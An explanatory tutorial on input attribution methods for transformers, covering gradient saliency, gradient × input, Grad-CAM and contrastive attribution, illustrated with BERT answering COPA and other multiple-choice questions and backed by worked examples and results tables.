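# Input attribution for transformers: finding which words drive a prediction, with BERT on multiple-choice questions as the example

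## What input attribution asks, and how BERT answers a multiple-choice question

Input attribution is a family of methods for finding which parts of an input drove a particular output of a machine-learning model. When the input is text, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the methods give each token a score. Researchers usually display the scores as a heat map, with each token in the text coloured by its score. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) mentions debugging wrong answers and spotting biases in a model's predictions as two common uses.

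COPA, a test of everyday causal reasoning, contains this question: "The woman hummed to herself. What was the cause?" The options are "She was in a good mood" and "She was nervous". BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, can learn to choose between them. If it chooses "She was in a good mood", input attribution estimates how much each token, such as "hummed", "good" or "mood", contributed to that choice.

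### One score per token

An attribution method takes a trained model, an input x of n tokens and a target output, which is the single number to explain, and returns one score per token, φ_1, …, φ_n. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the model as a function f whose output is one number. For a classifier, this number is the score of one class before the model turns its scores into probabilities. The target is therefore part of f, and changing it can change the attribution scores for the same sentence.

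A linear model needs no special attribution method. If f(x) = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b, then input i adds w_i x_i to the output whatever the other inputs are. Neural networks lose this property because they pass their inputs through many non-linear steps. Suppose BERT's score for the first option rises by 2 when "good" and "mood" are both present, but doesn't rise when either is missing. Deleting either word lowers the score by 2, so the two drops add up to 4, although the words together raised the score by only 2. The model doesn't determine how to divide that 2 between the words, so each attribution method needs its own rule. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want authors to report theirs along with the attribution map. In the 2026 lecture *Attribution, Tracing Influence to Inputs and Model Components*, Sarti deliberately leaves "relevance"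 vague because it is so hard to formalise what makes an input important.

The scores are also local, meaning that they describe one output on one input. Drawing conclusions about the model's general behavior requires repeating the computation over a dataset and checking whether the pattern holds. The scores also don't describe the processing between input and output. According to the course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7*, attribution identifies what the model used but not how the model used it.

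*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes two related kinds of attribution that use many of the same techniques as input attribution. Component attribution scores internal parts of the model, such as single neurons or whole layers, and training-data attribution scores the examples the model learned from.

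Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from causal effect. A causal effect is the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on a feature. Most attribution methods instead compute a quantity relative to a chosen reference input, which matches the causal effect only under extra assumptions. Without those assumptions, a score of 0.4 on "mood" does not show how the prediction would change if an editor replaced the word with "temper".

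### Faithful maps and plausible maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses two terms from earlier work to separate two ways a heat map can be good. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. It can be either one without the other. For the humming question, a map that colours "hummed" and "good mood" will convince nearly everyone. A map that colours the article "a" looks wrong, but it may be the faithful one, because "a" occurs more often in COPA's right options than in its wrong ones and a model can use that as a shortcut. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the shortcut with this same question.

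Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The worst outcome may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

They also invent a system to show how easily a test can measure the wrong thing. It colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon do better with these maps than without them, because coloured punctuation looks silly and makes them distrust the answer. But every map misrepresents what the model relied on, so better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness. People's approval of a map is not evidence either, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the map would not need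 it. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human-provided correct answers as a test of faithfulness, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation can be strictly faithful. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so there will always be some input on which the two differ. They propose judging faithfulness by degree instead, based on whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. They also identify an assumption behind heat maps, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They don't endorse this assumption, and the example of "good" and "mood" above violates it.

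### The parts of BERT that matter here

BERT is an old model, but it is still a good one to learn on. Its smaller version has 110 million parameters and runs on a laptop, so even a method that needs hundreds of passes through the model takes little compute. It gives each option exactly one number, which is a clear target for attribution. Researchers have also measured how it behaves on multiple-choice questions by other means, so we can compare a heat map with their results. The leading systems of late 2026 are much larger generative models, which would answer the humming question by writing out a letter, and interpretability research has largely moved to them. Much of what one learns from BERT carries over, since the newer models are built from the same kind of layers.

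*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. The model also uses special tokens that don't represent words. [CLS] starts every input. An input can hold two stretches of text, and [SEP] marks the end of each.

Each token enters the model as an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger one. The embedding is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second stretch of text.

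The embeddings then pass through 12 layers, or 24 in the larger version, and every layer contains an attention step that mixes information between positions. For position i the model computes a weight α_ij for every position j, with weights that are positive and add up to 1. It then adds to the vector at i a weighted sum of vectors derived from all the positions. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, give the rule for the weights:

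```
α = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)
```

Here Q and K are two learned transformations of the current vectors, d is the length of the vectors in K, and the softmax turns a row of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. Each layer runs 12 of these computations, called heads, in parallel in the smaller version of BERT and 16 in the larger. Between attention steps, a small network processes each position separately.

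Thus, one token can affect another's vector only through attention. This matters most for [CLS], which has the same embedding in every input, so any difference between its final vectors on two inputs comes from the other tokens through attention. BERT's attention runs in both directions, whereas in a GPT-style model a token receives information only from the tokens to its left.

BERT learns in two stages. In pre-training, on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, it learns to predict hidden words, most of them replaced by a special mask token. It also learns to tell, from the final [CLS] vector, whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text. In fine-tuning, training continues on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task, and all the parameters can change. For multiple-choice questions, Devlin and colleagues add only a single vector w to the model, with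 the same length as the [CLS] vector.

### From two sequences to one answer

BERT never receives the options side by side. For each option it gets a separate sequence, which joins that option to the premise or passage. Kavumba and colleagues order the two parts by the type of question. They assume that in a natural pair of sentences the cause comes first, so for a question about a cause they put the option before the premise, and for a question about an effect they put it after. The humming question becomes these two sequences:

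```
[CLS] she was in a good mood . [SEP] the woman hummed to herself . [SEP]
[CLS] she was nervous . [SEP] the woman hummed to herself . [SEP]
```

Counting full stops and special tokens, the first has 16 tokens and the second has 13, if the tokenizer leaves every word whole. Neither contains the words "What was the cause?" Only the order of the parts conveys the question, so a heat map of this model cannot colour the question's words.

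BERT encodes the first sequence and produces a final [CLS] vector c_1. It encodes the second, with the same parameters, and produces c_2. The option score of option j is the dot product of its vector with w, and a softmax over the options turns the scores into probabilities:

```
S_j = w · c_j
p_j = exp(S_j) / Σ_k exp(S_k)
```

The answer is the option with the highest score. Suppose the scores are S_1 = 2.0 for the good mood and S_2 = 0.5 for nervousness. Then p_1 = exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(0.5)), or about 0.82, and p_2 is about 0.18. With two options, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, since p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S_1 − S_2))). Kavumba and colleagues add a constant b to every score, but it cancels in the softmax and doesn't affect the answer. Fine-tuning adjusts w and the rest of BERT to raise the probability of the correct option.

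BERT encodes each option separately with the premise, so changing "nervous" to "furious" in the second option cannot change S_1. It can change p_1, but only through S_2 in the denominator. The premise goes through BERT twice, so "hummed" contributes separately to S_1 and S_2, and the two contributions may well have opposite signs. Separate encoding also means that adding an option doesn't change the others' scores. Lin, Zou and Ding (2021) relied on this in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension* to score 8,372 unrelated options against each of 346 exam questions.

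Even before fine-tuning, BERT does better than chance on COPA. Kavumba and colleagues used the larger BERT's next-sentence predictor, without any fine-tuning, to choose between COPA's options. It was right 65.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. After fine-tuning, accuracy averaged 76.5% over three runs that differed only in their random seed, with a spread of 2.7 points. An attribution explains a prediction from only one of those runs, and another run may give the same answer to the humming question because of different words.

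### Three sets of questions

Most attribution-related work on BERT's multiple-choice behaviour uses one of three datasets. Each question in Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* has a one-sentence premise and two alternatives, and the task is to pick the more likely cause or result. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) consists of questions that crowd-workers wrote from a graph of everyday concepts, with no passage to consult. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) collects reading-comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18.

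| Dataset | Questions | Options | What BERT receives with each option | Accuracy of the larger BERT | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 1,000 | 2 | a premise of one sentence | 76.5% (Kavumba and colleagues) | 100% on a sample of 100 |
| CommonsenseQA | 12,247 | 5 | the question alone, about 13 tokens | 55.9% (Talmor and colleagues) | 88.9% |
| RACE | 97,687 | 4 | a passage of about 322 words, and the question | 68.1% (Lin and colleagues) | 95% (estimated ceiling) |

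The scoring rule is the same for all three, and only the arrangement of the input text differs. For CommonsenseQA, Cui and colleagues build one sequence for each of the five candidate answers, with the question first and the answer second. For RACE, Lin and colleagues build one sequence for each of the four options, with the passage first, then a [SEP], then the question and option joined together.

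Readers need more from a heat map when the input is long. On the humming question, a reader can see all 16 scores at once and test any of them by editing the sentence. A RACE question has scores for several hundred tokens, and about a quarter of RACE questions require combining information from more than one sentence, according to crowd-worker labels collected by Lai and colleagues.

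## From image saliency maps to word scores

Researchers developed the main attribution methods on photographs and later applied them to text. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) traces the gradient-based methods back to image classifiers. The image versions are easier to visualize, but they rely on properties of pixels that tokens don't have.

### The gradient of a class score

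An image classifier turns the pixel values of an image I into a score S_c for each class c, such as "dog". A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it in the neighbourhood of any one image I_0. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the first-order Taylor expansion:

```
S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b,   where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I = I_0
```

The vector w is the gradient, with one derivative for each pixel value. If a pixel value's derivative is 4, raising the value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.04. A small change affects the score most at pixels with large derivatives, positive or negative. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue) and so three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value, so derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 give the pixel a saliency of 0.7. A single backward pass,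 the computation that produces gradients during training, computes all the derivatives.

Simonyan and colleagues tested these maps by using them to locate objects in photographs. They got 46.4% of the locations wrong, against 29.9% for the winner of that year's competition, which is impressive because their network was trained only on image labels, not object positions. But the test rewards maps that highlight the object, and a classifier may rely on something else. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) mentions a classifier that relied on watermarks to recognise horses. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight the watermark instead of the horse, so it would fail the test.

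### Grey squares and Grad-CAM

Another approach is to change the image and measure how the prediction changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square covered the face but not the ball, the network's top prediction was "tennis ball".

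This method, occlusion, runs the network separately for every position of the square. The map also depends on the square's size. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows an image where only the larger squares produce a map that concentrates on the main subject.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, gives maps similar to occlusion at a small fraction of the cost. It was designed for convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image layer by layer. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, its feature map, which records how strongly the filter responds at each place. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A_k of the last convolutional layer and computes a weight for each one, the average gradient of the class score over its grid. It then adds up the weighted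 maps and sets negative totals to zero:

```
α_k    = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j)
L(i,j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))
```

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Later layers respond to larger and more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers after the last convolution don't preserve spatial positions. The last convolutional layer still has a grid that matches the image, typically 14 by 14 cells, so Grad-CAM can enlarge its coarse map to the size of the image.

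Grad-CAM also separates classes better than pixel-level gradient methods. For a photograph with a cat and a dog, it highlights whichever animal is the target class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from the pixel-level methods looked nearly identical for the two classes. On one standard network, Grad-CAM's location error was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the method of Simonyan and colleagues.

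### Taking the gradient at the embedding

The gradient method works on text if we differentiate with respect to embeddings instead of pixels. We can't differentiate with respect to the words themselves, because a word like "hummed" can't be increased by 0.01. But BERT first turns each token into an embedding, and the option score varies smoothly with the numbers in that embedding.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* with three recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. The networks judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each word had a 60-dimensional embedding, and Li and colleagues displayed the absolute values of all 60 derivatives as a row of coloured cells. For "I hate the movie", the derivatives were largest at "hate" in all three networks.

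Li and colleagues also found a misleading map. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network had large derivatives only in the second clause. Yet it correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive. It must therefore have used "I hate the movie", where the derivatives were small. The researchers suspect that first derivatives approximate such a non-linear network too roughly.

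For BERT, write e_i for the embedding of token i and g_i for the gradient of the option score with respect to it. In the smaller BERT each g_i has 768 components, so the 16-token sequence about the good mood yields 12,288 derivatives. A heat map needs 16 scores. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give the two usual ways to reduce each gradient to one number:

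```
gradient length:    φ_i = ‖g_i‖ = √(Σ_k g_ik²)
gradient × input:   φ_i = g_i · e_i = Σ_k g_ik e_ik
```

The first score reduces the gradient to one number by taking its length, where Simonyan and colleagues took the maximum of three colour derivatives. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) derives the second. In the derivation, each position in the text has one switch per vocabulary word, set to 1 for the word that is there and 0 for all others. The switches select that word's row from the table of word vectors. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the switch that is on equals g_i · e_i, so gradient × input is the gradient with respect to the word's presence.

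Denil and colleagues used the absolute value of this product to rank words, and a similar product to rank whole sentences in film reviews. A separate classifier was right 82.8% of the time when given only the top-ranked fifth of each review's sentences, compared with 83.0% when given full reviews and 73.2% when given a random fifth.

### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose embeddings had three dimensions instead of 768, and a backward pass from the good-mood option's score gave these made-up gradients.

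| Token | Embedding e | Gradient g | Gradient length | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hummed | (−1, 1, 2) | (2, −2, 1) | √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3 | −2 − 2 + 2 = −2 |
| mood | (1, 2, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | √(0 + 1 + 1) ≈ 1.41 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |

By gradient length, "hummed" matters about twice as much as "mood". By gradient × input, "mood" comes first, and "hummed" counts against the option.

The two columns measure different things. Gradient length measures sensitivity, which is the most the score can change per unit of distance when the embedding moves very slightly. Moving the embedding of "hummed" by 0.1 in the direction that affects the score most changes the score by about 0.3, and doing the same for "mood" changes it by about 0.14. Because a length is never negative, it can't show whether a word is evidence for or against an option.

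Gradient × input estimates each word's signed contribution to the option score. Under the linear approximation, zeroing the embedding of "mood" would lower the score by 3, and zeroing the embedding of "hummed" would raise it by 2.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investment example. Suppose your capital in ten years is C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the amounts put into two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second. But if you have put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000. Someone who wants to know why BERT chose the good mood is usually asking about contributions.

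Gradient × input also requires choosing which vector to multiply by. BERT's embedding is a sum of word, position and segment vectors, so the gradient is the same for all three, but the products differ. The derivation by Denil and colleagues supports using the word vector alone.

Multiplying the gradient by the full sum would be a mistake at this point in BERT. The model normalises each summed vector to a fixed mean and spread before the first layer, so doubling the sum leaves the option score unchanged. Gradient × input, which is the derivative in that direction, is therefore practically zero for every token.

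### Which reduction works better on BERT

Contribution may be what we want to measure, but gradient × input estimates it poorly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues planted made-up tokens in the training data of text classifiers so that these tokens determined the label. BERT fine-tuned on this data correctly classified nearly 100% of test texts that contained the tokens. A BERT without that training scored 50% on the same texts, so the planted tokens must have driven the predictions.

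A faithful method should rank the planted tokens at the top. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, gradient length placed 87% to 100% of them there, while gradient × input placed only 29% to 59%.

Some researchers reduce the gradient to the plain average of its components, which also did badly, at 34% to 46%. Positive and negative components cancel in an average. In the table above, the 2 and −2 for "hummed" would cancel, leaving an average of 0.33, half that of "mood".

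However, the ranking of methods depends on the network. On an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, gradient × input beat gradient length in seven of the nine combinations. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each vector past a layer and add it to the layer's output, make its gradients less noisy.

The two reductions perform more similarly on newer models. Liu and colleagues compared them on six generative models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Across twelve pairings of model and dataset, each reduction produced the larger average drop six times, and the averages never differed by more than 0.11. Both produced much larger drops than choosing tokens at random. But gradient × input approximates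 the effect of zeroing an embedding, so this test may favour it.

Both reductions are still in use. *GBC* (2026), a method for optimising systems of several AI agents, can use either one to score how much one agent's output depends on another's.

For BERT, gradient length is the safer way to find the tokens that matter, at least when the model relies on particular words. Length is never negative, so finding out whether "hummed" raised or lowered an option's score requires another method. However, Bastings and colleagues worked with sentiment and toxicity classifiers, and multiple-choice questions depend more on how words in the option relate to words in the premise.

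### Where tokens differ from pixels

Slightly brightening one pixel of a photograph gives another possible photograph, but a small step away from the vector for "mood" doesn't reach another word, because BERT has only about 30,000 word vectors scattered through a space of 768 dimensions. The gradient g therefore describes how BERT would respond to inputs that no text can produce. We can also use the linear approximation for a real replacement, where changing the word's vector from e to e′ is predicted to change the score by g · (e′ − e), but the approximation may not hold over such a long step.

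Text also has no equivalent of a black image. Gradient × input measures contributions relative to an embedding of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. Even for images, the meaning of zero depends on how the pixels are encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports identical gradient maps for two handwritten-digit networks, one given pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other given the same values shifted to run from −1 to 0.

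Gradient × input doesn't have this property. A black pixel scores 0 in the first network because its value is 0, but in the second its value is -1, so it scores minus its gradient. For text, researchers who want a baseline other than zero use the mask token, padding or an average embedding. The choice strongly affects integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

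Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so a grey square can hide a dog's face. Hou and Castanon (2023) point out in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* that the important words in a film review may be far apart. In the humming question, "hummed" and "mood" belong together but are on opposite sides of a [SEP]. A window of three tokens could cover "in a good" and leave "mood" uncovered. Smoothing a coarse map, as Grad-CAM does, would spread the score of "mood" onto the full stop beside it.

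Finally, attention mixes information across positions. A cell in a convolutional feature map depends on a patch of the image around it, but after one attention step, the vector at any position in BERT can depend on every token. For example, Grad-CAM applied to BERT's last layer would highlight only [CLS], because the option score depends only on the final [CLS] vector and the gradient with respect to every other final vector is zero.

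BERT's internal vectors correspond more closely to the input tokens at their positions in earlier layers than in later ones. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimates how much each input token contributes to each vector. In the first three layers, the largest contributor is always the token at the same position. Some other token contributes more at 18% of positions in the sixth layer and at 30% in the last two. Even then, one can often tell from a vector which token it started as.

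*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) also finds little mixing between positions in each layer and connects this to pre-training. Most tokens that BERT receives are neither masked nor replaced, so it mainly learns to reproduce them. Each position therefore takes in information from other words gradually, but a score at the position of "mood" in layer 8 may still depend a good deal on "hummed".

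### Grad-CAM for transformer layers

Hou and Castanon still wanted to use the deeper layers. Earlier studies of BERT had found that the lower layers mostly carry word order and the middle layers syntax, while the last layers are the most specific to the task. A gradient taken at the embeddings passes through all of them. They instead start from a later layer and map its scores back to the tokens.

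They first compute gradient × activation at layer l, which means multiplying the vector h_i at each position by the gradient of the class score with respect to it. They then pass each h_i through the part of the pre-trained model that predicts hidden words. This produces a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and they keep the probabilities D(t, i) of the tokens t that occur in the input. Each token's score is a weighted sum over positions, with negative totals set to zero:

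```
s_t = max(0, Σ_i D(t, i) · (g_i · h_i))
```

If the vector at one position decodes as "mood" with probability 0.8 and "good" with probability 0.1, "mood" receives 80% of that position's score and "good" receives 10%.

Hou and Castanon tested this on a 12-layer version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. In one test they started with fully masked text and revealed the highest-scoring tokens first, and in the other they hid the highest-scoring tokens first. They measured the area under the accuracy curve in each test. A good method should give a large area when revealing tokens and a small area when hiding them.

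| Method | Film reviews, revealing | Film reviews, hiding | News topics, revealing | News topics, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Grad-CAM at the embeddings | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, best layer | 0.867 (layer 7) | 0.609 | 0.895 (layer 6) | 0.739 |
| Best competing method in each test | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.905 | 0.567 |

Decoding a middle layer clearly improved on Grad-CAM at the embeddings, but the comparison with other methods is less clear. On film reviews, the other methods were applied to a larger version of RoBERTa, so the scores aren't directly comparable. On news topics, the best scores on both tests came from a much slower method that averages the effect of adding each token over 25 random orders. Hou and Castanon also chose the best layers using results from these same tests, which favors their method. When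 they replaced Grad-CAM with a simpler gradient score on the news data, decoding layer 6 helped, but decoding layer 7 made both results worse than no decoding.

Hou and Castanon also compared the 50 most important tokens for each class. Their method's lists for world news and sport shared no tokens, while the 25-orders method's lists shared 20, including "Reuters" and "Thursday". They count low overlap in their method's favour, since a token that indicates one class shouldn't also indicate another. But this is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. If the classifier does use "Reuters" as evidence for several classes, a faithful list for each of those classes should include it.

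Hou and Castanon tested their formula only on classification of single texts. It gives each distinct token one score, however often the token occurs. In a multiple-choice question from RACE, a word from the option may also appear several times in the passage. Every occurrence would get the same colour, so the map could not show whether BERT relied on the word in the passage or in the option.

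## Choosing the output to explain

A multiple-choice question has several outputs we could explain. In the humming question, let A be the good mood and B be nervousness. We can explain A's option score S_A, its probability p_A, or the gap S_A − S_B. The output we choose can change which word ranks highest, even with the same model, input and attribution method.

### Option score, probability and gap

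The option score is the simplest target, but only the gap between the scores affects the answer. Fine-tuning doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores, because its objective depends only on the probabilities. A word that raises both scores equally can therefore get a high attribution for S_A without affecting BERT's choice.

The probability p_A takes the other option into account. With two options, the chain rule gives its gradient:

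```
p_A   = σ(S_A − S_B),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))
σ′(z) = σ(z) (1 − σ(z))
∇p_A  = p_A (1 − p_A) ∇(S_A − S_B)
```

The factor p_A(1 − p_A) is the same for every token in a question, so a method that takes a single gradient ranks the tokens in the same order whether the output is the probability or the gap.

The factor matters when we compare questions. If S_A = 4 and S_B = 1, then p_A is about 0.95 and the factor is about 0.045, so every probability gradient is about 22 times smaller than the corresponding gap gradient. If the gap is 10, the factor is about 0.00005. A heat map with a fixed colour scale would then be almost blank, even if some words had a large effect on the gap. The factor is largest, at 0.25, when the options tie, so averaging probability gradients over a dataset would give a tied question more than five times the weight of a question with scores of 4 and 1. Gradients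 of the log probability also shrink when the model is confident in A, because their factor is 1 − p_A, which is about 0.047 for scores of 4 and 1.

Probabilities also distort the measured effects of deleting words. When the gap is 3, a deletion that lowers it by 1 lowers p_A by about 0.07, but a deletion that raises it by 1 raises p_A by only about 0.03. The two words have equal and opposite effects on the gap, yet the one that supports the answer looks more than twice as important.

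With more than two options, the gradient of the probability mixes several gaps:

```
∇p_A = p_A Σ_{k≠A} p_k ∇(S_A − S_k)
```

An explanation of the top option's probability weights each rival by the rival's own probability. Suppose BERT gives the five options of a CommonsenseQA question probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The runner-up has 0.30 of the rivals' combined 0.40, or three quarters of the weight, so explaining the gap between the top two options captures most of what explaining the probability would. Computing a separate map for each rival takes more work, but it can show that different words ruled out different options.

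### Combining the copies of the premise

Because BERT encodes each option separately, the gradient of the gap is the gradient of S_A for a token in A's sequence and minus the gradient of S_B for a token in B's sequence. A map of A's sequence alone therefore looks the same whether we explain the score or the gap. The results differ once we combine the attributions for the copies of the premise.

"Hummed" is the 12th token of A's sequence and the 9th token of B's. The two copies have different position vectors and different neighbours, but they come from the same word in the question, so editing that word changes both. The word's contribution to the gap is its contribution to S_A minus its contribution to S_B. The following numbers are invented.

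| Word | Adds to S_A | Adds to S_B | Adds to S_A − S_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| hummed (premise) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| good (option A) | 0.9 | not in this sequence | 0.9 |
| nervous (option B) | not in this sequence | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The single score S_A ranks "hummed" first and "good" second. The gap ranks "good" first and "hummed" last, because "hummed" raised both explanations' scores by nearly the same amount. The gap also includes "nervous", which helped A by lowering its rival's score. A map of S_A could not show that effect. Adding the values for the two copies of "hummed" would give 2.2 and make it look like the most important word by far, even though it barely affected the choice.

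Signed scores such as gradient × input can be subtracted directly, but gradient vectors have to be subtracted before their length is taken. Suppose the gradient for "hummed" is (2, −2, 1) in A's sequence and (−2, 2, 1) in B's. Both have length 3, so subtracting the lengths gives 0. But the gradient of the gap between the two option scores is (4, −4, 0), which has length 5.7. Changing the word's vector in either of the first two dimensions moves the option scores in opposite directions, so "hummed" matters a great deal to the choice.

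Words that appear in both options should be scored separately, because a question-writer can change one option without changing the other. Both options here begin with "she was", so each "she" and each "was" needs its own score.

### Contrastive attribution

Explaining a gap is called contrastive attribution. The output that the model could have produced instead is the foil. An early version for text classifiers, *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), projects the model's internal representation of the input onto the space that separates the predicted label from one alternative. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended the idea to models that predict the next word. They replaced the target's output q_target with the difference q_target − q_foil in three existing methods:

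```
gradient length:    φ_i = ‖∇_i (q_target − q_foil)‖
gradient × input:   φ_i = ∇_i (q_target − q_foil) · e_i
erasure:            φ_i = fall in (q_target − q_foil) when e_i becomes zero
```

Their gradient length is the sum of the components' absolute values, instead of the square root of the sum of their squares. For BERT, q_target and q_foil would be S_A and S_B.

"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" gives an example in which GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains the "-ing" ending, but not why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". A contrastive explanation compares the prediction with a chosen alternative, called the foil. When the foil is "crying", "dog" raises the preference for "barking", and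 when the foil is "walking", "stop" does. A next-word prediction combines decisions about grammar, topic and tone, and the choice of foil determines which of them the attribution explains.

Yin and Neubig checked whether the maps highlighted the words that determine which prediction is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the plural "teenagers" rules out "herself". They wrote rules to find such words in 12 sets of sentence pairs and tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). Contrastive maps matched the expected words better overall, while ordinary maps sometimes did no better than random scores. The advantage of contrastive maps tended to grow with the distance between the expected word and the prediction. But the expected words come from grammar rather than from the model, so a match is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

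They also ran a user study in which ten graduate students in machine learning saw a sentence and two candidate words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had preferred. The students made 4,000 guesses in total. GPT-2 was wrong on half of the examples, so knowing English well wasn't enough to predict its choices.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
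|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 48.25% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.62% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

The contrast raised users' accuracy at predicting the model's output by about 1.5 percentage points for both methods, a statistically significant but small gain. For erasure, the share of explanations that users rated useful rose by 18 points. Even with the best maps, users' predictions were barely better than chance when GPT-2 was wrong.

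Foils of the same kind tend to produce similar maps. Yin and Neubig computed maps for thousands of foils and grouped those with similar maps. When the target was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other female pronouns. This suggests that the choice of foil affects which kind of evidence the map shows. In a multiple-choice question, a map of "good mood" against "nervous" may therefore look very different from a map of "good mood" against "a singer".

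Liu and colleagues found that a specific target isn't always necessary. On the six generative models from their comparison, they tested two scores that don't refer to any particular next word. One measures how much a token influences the direction that changes the whole predicted distribution most, and the other measures how much it influences the model's confidence. These scores significantly outperformed gradient × input and integrated gradients in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, even though the test measured the fall in one word's log-probability. Most of the differences were modest. On one Qwen model, for example, the average fall was 1.55 with the confidence score and 1.39 with gradient × input.

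This result challenges contrastive attribution less than it may seem to. Liu and colleagues compared their scores with methods that explain a single output, not with methods that explain the gap between two outputs. A word's log-probability depends on the other candidates' scores as well as its own, so a method that ignores those scores is at a disadvantage. And when there are only two options, explaining the whole distribution amounts to explaining the gap between them.

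### When the answer is a letter

A generative model usually receives all the options in one prompt, each labeled with a letter, and answers with a letter. The premise appears only once, so there are no copies to combine. But the model processes the options together, so changing "nervous" to "furious" in option B can also change its score for the letter A.

The letter also adds a step between understanding the question and answering it. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this step in DeepMind's Chinchilla family of language models, using MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. They scored the models both by the probability of each letter and by the probability of each option's text.

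| Model size | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by option text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model encoded some of the answers but couldn't give the matching letters. It also failed at a synthetic task that involved finding the option with a given token and giving that option's letter, which required no factual knowledge. An attribution map of its letter output would therefore explain little about the knowledge it encoded.

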